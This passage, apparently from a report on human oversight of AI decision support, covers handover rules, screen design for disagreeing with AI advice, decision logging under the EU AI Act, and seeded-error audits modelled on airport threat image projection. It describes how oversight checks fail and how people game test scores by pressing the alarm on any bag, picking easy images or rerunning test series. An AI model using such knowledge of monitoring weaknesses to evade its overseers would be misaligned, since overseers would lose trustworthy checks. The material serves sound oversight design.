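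An earlier Utah pilot shows why rules for transferring authority must specify who is told about the change. Since January 2026, software from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of protest, in which they complained about how late the board had learned of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended and that the state refused, judging the software to be "operating safely at the standard of care". Nolla Health, by contrast, worked with the board before its own launch.

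A third pilot, in which software from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, has the best rule for returning authority to a person. DevStyler reports that the software must pass the patient to a clinician after certain events, including signs of suicidal thinking, mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. Patients can also ask for a human review, which is valuable because it works even when the software has failed to notice a problem.

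### Aviation proposals on delegated authority

Air taxis may eventually carry passengers with no pilot on board to follow an advisory. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi imagines one flying over a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route, its radio link weakens and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard software, a remote operator and air traffic control might each have some claim to decide what the taxi does next.

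Yi proposes that regulators sort decisions into those that software may make alone, those that need a person's confirmation, and emergency decisions that software may make alone but people must review afterwards. The scheme has no separate category for decisions that a person can veto while the software is acting. That may be wise for an aircraft with a weak radio link, because a remote operator who cannot see the situation or contact the aircraft could not use a veto effectively.

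Under Yi's proposal, which is not binding, any permission for a system to make a decision would have to meet five conditions. The system must have the legal right to make the decision (authority), and there must be evidence that it performs well in that setting (assurance). Investigators must be able to reconstruct what happened, including any handover (auditability). Someone must check whether the permission still holds when the weather, the data or the software changes (adaptability), and a person or organisation must be able to explain and correct the result (answerability). Yi also wants each handover to be a "governed event" that leaves a record.

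The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems into levels of human-AI teaming, based on how people and software share the work. A system's level helps determine how much evidence it needs before it flies. But the level describes the intended division of work, and a thunderstorm may force that division to change mid-flight, so an operator would also need a rule for transferring authority.

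### A transfer rule for the sepsis alert

Yi's condition of adaptability applies to the sepsis ward, where the software kept producing scores without the cardiology notes. Under a transfer rule, staff would take back the job of spotting sepsis whenever any type of record went missing.

| Question | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers the transfer? | One type of patient record stops reaching the software for 15 minutes, or the senior doctor on call switches the alert off |
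| Who hears about it? | Every ward screen shows "no sepsis score", and IT phones the senior doctor and the nurse in charge of each ward |
| Who answers meanwhile? | The nurse in charge, for a bedside check of every patient every four hours; the senior doctor, for finding the staff to do it |
| How does authority return? | IT confirms that the data are complete, the senior doctor restarts the alert, and each nurse in charge acknowledges the restart |

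The message on the screen matters because a ward with no alerts looks the same whether the patients are well or the software has stopped. The bedside checks also need staff. Checking 24 patients every four hours, at five minutes each, takes two hours, or half of one nurse's time. If the hospital cannot find that nurse at three in the morning, it cannot carry out its fallback.

Like the controller at Überlingen, the nurses will not know at first that anything has changed. For up to 15 minutes, the software may score patients on incomplete data while nurses treat the scores as normal. The head of IT chose this delay to avoid false alarms from brief faults and should answer for that choice. Nurses should reassess any patient whom the software scored during the delay.

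## Designing the decision so that the operator can disagree

Most of the time no transfer rule applies, because the software is working and the operator only decides whether to accept its advice. How easily the operator can disagree depends on the people who designed the screen and the procedure around it. They chose when the advice appears, what evidence comes with it, how many options remain, how long the operator has to decide, and how much trouble it is to refuse. Researchers have tested some of these choices far more thoroughly than others.

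### When the advice appears

One way to protect an operator's judgement is to ask for it before showing the machine's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups it with other methods that make people weigh the evidence for themselves. The main alternative is to help people understand the system, for example by explaining its advice or stating how certain it is.

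A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested cognitive forcing with an AI system that the researchers deliberately made worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the trial, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help while its reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

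In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could answer correctly only by disagreeing with it. They must therefore have rejected its advice more than half the time, yet most did not report a fault. At the start they had the opposite problem, since accepting all its advice would have made about 90% of their answers correct.

Forming a view first did not help. In the last stage, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was a laboratory test of one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real software seldom fails so abruptly. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that stage, and Neely gives no figure for physicians working without the AI, so how much of the decline came from bad advice is unclear.

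In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors answer before or after seeing the analysis of an AI that is usually right. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Those who answered first scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, and neither group reliably differed from it.

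The trial also revealed a flaw in the second-opinion arrangement. The AI had access to the doctor's answer before producing its own, so its opinion could not be independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A designer could avoid this by making the software produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hiding that answer until the doctor has finished.

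Neither trial gives hospitals reason to expect that doctors will make better decisions if they have to judge a case before seeing the AI's result. Hospitals may still have a legal reason to require this, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan alone first.

### How many options remain

Software can also restrict disagreement by removing options. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery flight. After 30 seconds, a sound warned of a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video stopped, six actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others.

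In the first nine rounds, one of the remaining actions always saved the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had a failure to judge. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People left with one action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less, which fits the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. Only the people with one action chose more accurately, and they also decided faster.

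That gain in accuracy cannot be expected from real software, because the researchers had made sure that the one remaining action was correct. If an AI left only one action and was right 80% of the time, the operator could do no better than 80% unless rejecting its advice sometimes helped. Rejecting the advice never helped in this experiment, because a drone with no instruction crashed anyway.

The paper's abstract reports that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The counts of rejected actions add up to 50 in the results, while the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions, although 274 people making ten decisions each would make 2,740. On any of these figures, people rejected everything less than 2% of the time, so the main findings stand.

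Surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives a likely explanation. The wrong actions that stayed available were the ones people in a previous study had chosen most often, so the simulated AI had removed mistakes that few people would have made and left the tempting ones.

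Narrowing the options worked much better in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI scored each action from 0 to 1, and the system offered only those that scored within a set distance of the best. For example, if four actions scored 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, a distance of 0.1 would leave two and a distance of 0.4 would leave three. The system also added a small random amount to every score except the highest, to help the researchers search for the best distance. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI alone.

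The two experiments are compatible if narrowing the options helps only when the software removes mistakes that people would make, and people can still contribute by choosing among the remaining options. Straitouri and colleagues point out that a doctor may learn things from talking with a patient that the software never receives. But the players in their experiment could not choose an action outside the narrowed set. On a ward, the software may have hidden the right treatment, so the doctor needs a quick way to bring back the full list.

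Giving operators only one option also causes harms that appear more slowly. In the 2024 report, people with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten rounds. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the result. Operators who cannot disagree openly may do so in ways that are not logged as overrides.

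A second option does not give the operator a real choice if it is obviously bad. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as human oversight under rules such as the EU AI Act. A screen that offers a doctor treating sepsis only "give fluid" or "do nothing" is close to a pseudo-choice. Adding "give antibiotics and a small volume of fluid, then reassess" would give the doctor a real choice.

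### What evidence to show

Explaining the advice does not reliably help people to reject it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching, with AI suggestions shown as a label alone, with written reasoning, or with highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion in any of these forms made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion. Tutors who saw only a wrong label made mistakes about two-thirds of the time, and members of the public about three-quarters.

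The psychologist Linda Skitka's work for NASA suggests that people often do not look at evidence that a machine is wrong. In one experiment (Skitka, *Automation*), 80 students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still did slightly better overall, because it was usually right.

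These students might have checked the gauges and preferred the computer, or they might not have checked. To find out, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each question stated how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. On average, the 70 students showed no preference for the computer, and their choices followed the stated reliability. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges.

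A designer can act on this by putting the evidence against a recommendation next to it. The sepsis screen could show "heart failure" and "cardiology notes not received" beside the score, so that the doctor would not have to open another record. But the scenario questions were much simpler than decisions on a ward, since they involved only two sources and no time pressure. On a ward, somebody has to decide which of a patient's many facts to show beside the score. A stated reliability can also hide poor results for one group of patients, as with the diabetes predictor.

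### How long the operator has

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training for such a complex system. More time might not have saved the aircraft if the operators had spent it looking at wrong information.

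None of these experiments varied only the time allowed, so a designer cannot use them to determine how many seconds are enough. An organisation has to measure how long attentive operators need for its own task, as in the simulator test for the air traffic controller.

Cummings favours giving operators more of the work when conditions change unpredictably, because it keeps them engaged, even though it is less efficient. But the extra work takes time that they need for checking. Among doctors in the diagnosis trial who followed the instructions, those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. A similar delay on each of the hospital's 27 daily sepsis alerts would take about 40 minutes of nursing time a day and postpone treatment for the patients who do have sepsis.

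### Adding a second reviewer

Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. In another flying experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every automated instruction. In training, some learned that they could check the instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about the two kinds of error that automation encourages and how to avoid them.

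Neither the second person nor the prompt reduced errors, and telling people they must verify did not help significantly. Only the training about errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

One explanation for the second person's failure is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Cummings therefore suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision. But the experiment made it hard for the second person to help, because both students watched the same display and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The result is evidence against asking two busy people to monitor something together, but the experiment did not test a second reviewer who examines the case separately, without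 knowing what the first decided.

Separate review by a second nurse, at ten minutes for each of 10,000 alerts a year, would take about 1,670 extra hours, roughly one full-time post. If nurses disagreed with one alert in 20, reviewing only those 500 cases would take about 83 hours. But then a nurse who disagreed would have to wait for a colleague and defend the decision, while a nurse who agreed could move on to the next patient.

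### What an override costs

On many screens the operator can accept advice with one click but must fill in a form to reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls rejecting wrong advice a corrective override and rejecting correct advice a detrimental override. The form may discourage both kinds of override. No one seems to have measured how the effort of overriding changes the balance between them, but the earlier example of two operators suggests why that balance matters.

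Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, operator A's overrides corrected 10 errors and introduced 20, while operator B's corrected 28 and introduced 2. If a tedious form stopped half of each kind of override, A's remaining errors would fall from 60 to 55, but B's would rise from 24 to 37. The form would slightly reduce the harm from poor judgement, but lose much of the benefit of good judgement. An organisation with many operators like A would do better to train them or show them better evidence.

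A fairer arrangement makes agreeing and disagreeing equally easy and subjects both to review. The hospital could review the 500 overrides and a random 500 of the acceptances, which would take about 167 hours in total. Nurses would then have less reason to accept an alert just to avoid being questioned, though they might still fear a reprimand for late treatment. Urgent treatment should not wait for either review.

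### Making operators explain themselves

Designers often require operators to give a reason for an override, hoping this will make them think. Several experiments have tested whether people check automation more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions, though none directly tested the effect of requiring a reason for an override. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which participants who had to justify their strategies and outcomes in simulated flights missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall.

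Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and telling them that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the announcement added little to what professionals already expect of themselves. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

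The timing and the audience may matter too. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found the greatest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but not to whom. A reason box that appears only after a nurse has rejected an alert gives no warning beforehand, although nurses who use the system often will come to expect it. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long such effects last.

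What people are accountable for also matters. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament, not about AI, with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning led people to share knowledge more effectively. A reason box makes nurses accountable only for their reasoning. For them to be accountable for accuracy, they would have to find out which of their patients had sepsis, and the hospital would have to judge them on many decisions rather than one.

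### A redesigned sepsis alert

The hospital could make the following choices for its alert. Several of them rest on reasoning more than on experiments.

| Choice | The redesigned alert | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The alert appears first, since its purpose is to draw attention to a patient | Neither trial found a gain in accuracy from judging first |
| Options | The doctor sees several reasonable treatments and can open the full list | Conflicting: narrowing helped in the wildfire game, but in the drone task only a single, correct option did |
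| Evidence | Heart disease and missing data appear beside the score | Some, from simple scenarios |
| Time | The hospital times attentive nurses and staffs the ward to match | No direct test |
| Second reviewer | A colleague separately reviews equal numbers of overrides and acceptances | Shared monitoring failed; no direct test of separate review |
| Cost of an override | Rejecting takes one tap, as accepting does | No direct test |
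| Explanation | Nurses know before the shift that a colleague may review any decision, and later learn the diagnosis | Conflicting: accountability helped participants in one simulation but not professional pilots |
| Training | Nurses practise on examples of both kinds of automation error | Students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events |

For the patient with heart failure, showing the evidence beside the score would probably have been the most useful change, because the doctor already had the authority to refuse the fluid.

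## Recording and auditing decisions made with AI

The redesigned sepsis alert should make it easier for a doctor to disagree, but the hospital can only find out whether it does by recording what each person saw and did. An ordinary system log may include little more than the recommendation and the user's click to accept it. In the control-room case, the log left out the faulty sensor, the phone call and the supervisor's standing permission.

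### The decision record

A useful record of one decision has eight items. The middle column applies them to the patient with heart failure.

| Item | On the sepsis ward | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pulse, blood pressure and temperature at 02:58; no cardiology notes | Whether the software lacked the notes or had them and gave them too little weight |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with an alert threshold of 0.60 | Whether an update or a new threshold produced the alert, and which other patients it affected |
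| Recommendation | "Likely sepsis: start protocol" | Whether the clinicians followed the advice or departed from it |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | Whether anyone could have seen that this was a borderline case |
| Time shown | On the ward screen at 03:02; opened at 03:09 | How long the nurse had to check |
| Operator's action | The nurse called at 03:12; the doctor ordered antibiotics and fluid at 03:20 | Who decided what |
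| Reason | "Low blood pressure, followed protocol" | Whether the doctor weighed the risk to the heart or never thought of it |
| Outcome | Fluid on the lungs by 05:40; final diagnosis added later | Whether the alert was right, and whether the software is getting worse |

The software should save a copy of the input rather than a link to the patient's file, because files change. If the IT department restores the cardiology notes the next morning, an investigator who opens the file a week later will find heart failure on the first page and may conclude that the doctor ignored it.

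The hospital also needs to keep the scores that fell below the threshold. A nurse may have decided not to act because no alert came, and a record that begins with an alert would omit that decision. Without those scores, the committee cannot work out how many more infections a lower threshold would have caught.

Reasons are the hardest item to collect. People who explain a decision after the outcome is known tend to fit their reasons to the outcome. The hospital could instead show the same short list of reasons as soon as a nurse accepts or rejects an alert. Some nurses will tap whatever is at the top, so a reviewer should be suspicious if one reason accounts for nearly every decision. Staff are also unlikely to give honest reasons unless the hospital protects the records from misuse.

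### The 2024 strikes in Iraq

On 2 February 2024, the US military carried out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria after an attack on a base in Jordan killed three US service members. Later that month, Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that AI had helped to narrow down the targets. Its source was Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in satellite images and other data. Moore said Maven helped to find possible targets but not to verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end."

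One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to his family. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night, and sent his family a letter of condolence that did not explain the circumstances. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

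Both answers could be true if nobody recorded what AI contributed to each strike. If the files have no place for this information, investigators will find no sign of AI in them whether or not analysts used it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets. Central Command did not elaborate, so it may hold records that the spokesperson could not see or disclose.

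No public evidence shows that a software error led to al-Rawi's death. Someone may have chosen the wrong car, or the car may have been the intended target and nobody noticed a person beside it. Maven could have contributed to the first mistake and played no part in the second. It would help to know whether Maven was involved, because US officials have said that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). An investigator who knew that Maven had proposed the car would ask how an analyst had confirmed it. Investigators also can't test Moore's assurance that a person checked every step involving AI unless they know which steps in this strike used it.

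Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. A state can classify its records and still meet this responsibility, since an investigator with the right clearance can read them. The US agency that took over Maven has since created a standard label for intelligence that AI has generated. The label will help only if it is included in the file on the strike, and it is lost if an analyst copies the coordinates into another system by hand. Analysts could not reliably remember which targets came from AI, since Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to the agency's then director.

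### A pilot that logged every recommendation

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn information about floods and heatwaves into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. In interviews, city staff testing the system asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The pilot therefore logged every recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources. Staff rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 5.

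The evidence for Lim's claim that the logging raised trust is weak. The comparison figure, 3.4, comes from people using ordinary dashboards, so the difference in trust also reflects Climate RADAR's other differences, including clearer advice and a lower workload. More trust may not be an improvement if staff check a system less carefully because they know it keeps records.

The three logged items would let an investigator find which version of the model gave bad advice and what data it had used, but not what an official did with the advice. For the most consequential actions, such as sounding a citywide siren or opening a shelter, a person must confirm the decision, and the system records the rationale and the evidence. It also stores hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, for the data, the model and its instructions. If somebody alters a file, its hash no longer matches the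 stored one. But nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash, so the city has to keep the files as well.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. For most systems, the Act does not specify which data to record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out.

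Article 12 specifies the contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list covers only input that produced a match, so an auditor could not use the required logs to find people the system failed to recognise. It also omits how long the verifiers looked at the result and whether they disagreed.

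According to the European Commission, an organisation that uses a system must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that the provider must also keep the logs it controls. A hospital therefore needs to know who controls which logs. If the sepsis software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may have no log of its own, so its contract should give it a copy. The hospital should also keep the logs for as long as a patient can sue. Otherwise, if a patient complains after seven months, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the evidence, unless the rules on medical records require it to keep the log for longer.

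These duties follow the same timetable as those on human oversight, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The European Union cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement, and those standards may eventually give more detail about what a log should contain. For now, Article 12 does not expressly require a hospital to record a doctor's reason or a patient's outcome.

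### Fictional threats at airports

A complete record shows what operators did with each recommendation, but not which recommendations were wrong. A seeded-error test avoids this problem because the tester inserts the errors and knows where they are. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

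When a security officer presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 3% of the images the officers saw contained a fictional threat.

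The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to compare officers fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than luck. For most of the period, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

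They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Officers found 79% of these items. A score one standard deviation higher on fictional threats went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But officers caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so an airport should not expect an officer who catches 90% of fictional threats to catch 90% of real ones.

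The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection, so the officers were searching the images themselves rather than checking a machine's output, and the results do not measure automation bias. To test for this bias in a recommendation system, an organisation has to insert wrong advice. A radiology department could add an old scan with a known brain bleed to the day's queue, together with a false all-clear from the AI. Once the radiologist had recorded a decision, the software would reveal the test and remove the scan before the report reached anyone.

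That safeguard is harder to copy on the sepsis ward. A false alert about a real patient would take a nurse away from others who need care, and a nurse can't visit an invented patient. The hospital would have to test nurses in a simulator or on old cases, where they know they are being watched.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that operators miss a proportion p of wrong recommendations, and that each test is independent of the others. The probability that they catch one wrong recommendation is 1 − p, so the probability that they catch all of n is

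(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no misses is 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 in 28 tests and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 in 29. The second figure is below 5%, so 29 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 5% takes 59 tests without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives the approximate number of tests needed, here 30 and 60.

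The 95% describes how the method performs. Operators who miss 10% or more of wrong recommendations would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 29 tests without a miss. The 95% is not the probability that the miss rate is below 10%, which would also depend on what was known before the tests.

If the organisation is willing to accept one miss, it needs more tests.

| Misses in the test | To support a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
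|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |

It should choose the row before testing starts, because even good operators often miss a wrong recommendation. An operator who misses only 2% of them has about a 70% chance of missing at least one in 59 tests.

The same calculation applies to the first 100 and 500 patients in Utah's acne pilot. If physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, that supports a rate of harm below about 3%. Finding none among the first 500 would support a rate below 0.6%. At 200 patients a week, a rate just under 0.6% would still mean about one harmful prescription a week. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring in any of the first 500.

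Those figures assume that the physicians notice every harmful prescription. If they notice only 80%, finding none among 500 patients supports a harmful-prescription rate below about 0.75%. This estimate also applies only to later patients who resemble the first 500 and receive prescriptions from the same version of the software.

A department may run enough tests to assess its overall performance but far too few to assess one person. A radiology department that reads 10,000 scans a year and adds a test to every fiftieth scan would run 200 tests, or ten for each of 20 radiologists. Ten tests without a miss are evidence only that a radiologist's miss rate is below 26%. By comparison, the average officer at the airport had 345 tests every six months.

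A catch rate also doesn't count how often operators reject correct advice, and those rejections made operator A's check harmful in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations. A radiologist who rejected every all-clear would pass all such tests. The department therefore also has to review a sample of ordinary cases to see how often the radiologist rejected correct advice.

### Noticing and gaming the tests

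Operators who recognise a test may catch an error they would otherwise have missed. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 test images. After correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

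If officers caught every unrealistic threat and 80% of the others, they would score about 87%. An organisation can look for this effect by asking operators afterwards which cases they thought were tests, then calculating the catch rate without those cases. It can also compare that rate with how often operators caught real errors that a later review uncovered, much as Buser and colleagues did with covert tests.

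Another problem is that officers may come to know the images. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether greater skill or familiarity was the cause. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which could leave more than half of the original ones in use at the end. British rules likewise require 10% of a set of images to be changed before the set can be approved again, according to the CAA's *Threat image projection*.

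Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, which gives officers a reason to press the button for almost any bag. Officers who did so would miss very few fictional threats, but the queue would grow and staff would waste time on searches. The system in the study did not supply usable data on false alarms, so the score alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

Supervisors can also influence the results. Rapiscan, which makes X-ray machines, advertises that a supervisor can change how often test images appear and which categories they come from. Supervisors need some of that control, but a supervisor who is judged on the scores could choose easier images. The auditor should set the tests, and the system should log every change to the settings.

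A manager can also cheat without touching the images, by repeating a series of tests until one goes well. Operators who miss 10% of wrong recommendations have a 4.7% chance of catching all 29 in a series. If the manager runs the series 20 times, the chance that at least one is perfect rises to 62%. An auditor should therefore ask for every series the organisation began, including any that it abandoned.

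### Auditing each role

Seeded-error tests measure only the operator, but the hospital's role table includes other people. An audit of the whole table has to establish whether each person knew of their duty, could carry it out, and did. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly requires an overseer to have causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, and self-control.

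The auditor can take each duty through five steps.

1. Choose the occasions to examine, including nights and weekends. The department under audit should not choose them.
2. Ask the role holder and the deputy to describe the duty before showing them the table. They should know what would make them act and whom they would tell.
3. Ask them to carry it out while the auditor watches. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time, which somebody should try at three in the morning as well as at noon.
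4. Look for evidence that they acted when the duty arose. The earlier arithmetic applies here too: if the auditor picks 59 days at random and finds that somebody performed a daily check on all of them, that supports a failure rate below 5%.
5. Follow what they reported to the person they answer to, and find out whether that person asked questions or changed anything.

IAPP recommends looking for five kinds of evidence: a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the trigger for intervening, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An audit at the sepsis hospital might produce these results.

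| Role holder and duty | Knew? | Could act? | Did act? | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of IT: check the daily data report | Yes | Yes | On 41 of 59 days | The head of IT |
| Lead sepsis consultant: review the threshold | Yes | No, because the supplier sent no figures | No | The procurement director, whose contract did not require them |
| Patient's nurse: assess each flagged patient | Yes | By day, but not with nine patients at night | After 12 of 59 night alerts | The medical director, who approved a ward with too few nurses |
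| Senior doctor on call: switch the alert off if it fails | One of three doctors did | Yes, once shown how | No occasion arose | The medical director, to whom the doctors answer |

An auditor who checked only whether people had acted would have reported failures by the head of IT, the consultant and the nurse, but overlooked the doctors. The nurse's record looks the worst of the four, although the nurse had the least power to improve it. The consultant still needs to say whether they told anyone that the figures had not arrived.

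The auditor should be someone who did not buy the software, approve it or set its threshold. At this hospital, the patient safety manager should not lead the audit either, because it covers the manager's own monitoring of the alert. Britain divides responsibility for airport tests similarly. A separate assessor reports on a testing system that connects to the X-ray machines, the Department for Transport uses the report to decide whether to approve the system, and the CAA oversees the assessors.

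An outside auditor is more independent but knows less about how the ward works, and may mistake a gap in the notes for carelessness when the ward's staff all know what it means. The hospital could pair the auditor with a nurse from another ward. The board should appoint both and receive their report directly, because a manager who can end the auditor's contract has some influence over the findings.

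### Checklists or experiments?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect audits under the AI Act to fall between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might check whether somebody has warned the overseers about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This takes little effort, but the sepsis hospital could tick both boxes while its night nurses assess only one in five flagged patients.

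An experiment measures whether overseers detect bad output and correct it. It needs experts in psychology or in how people use computers, and its results may not apply to another setting. Nobody has established when or how often to repeat it, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Fifty-nine tests at five minutes each take about five hours of operators' time, but somebody first has to prepare 59 believable errors, and a different ward may need its own set.

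Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, perhaps by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That could miss the most worrying cases, because a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is failing. It would be safer to use the checklist to find missing or unusable parts, such as a stop button that nobody can reach, and to run seeded-error tests on a fixed schedule regardless of the checklist result.

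They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can later justify whatever it did as the best possible option. A written pass mark makes this harder. If the radiology department commits in January to no more than one miss in 93 tests, it cannot easily describe four misses in June as a good result.

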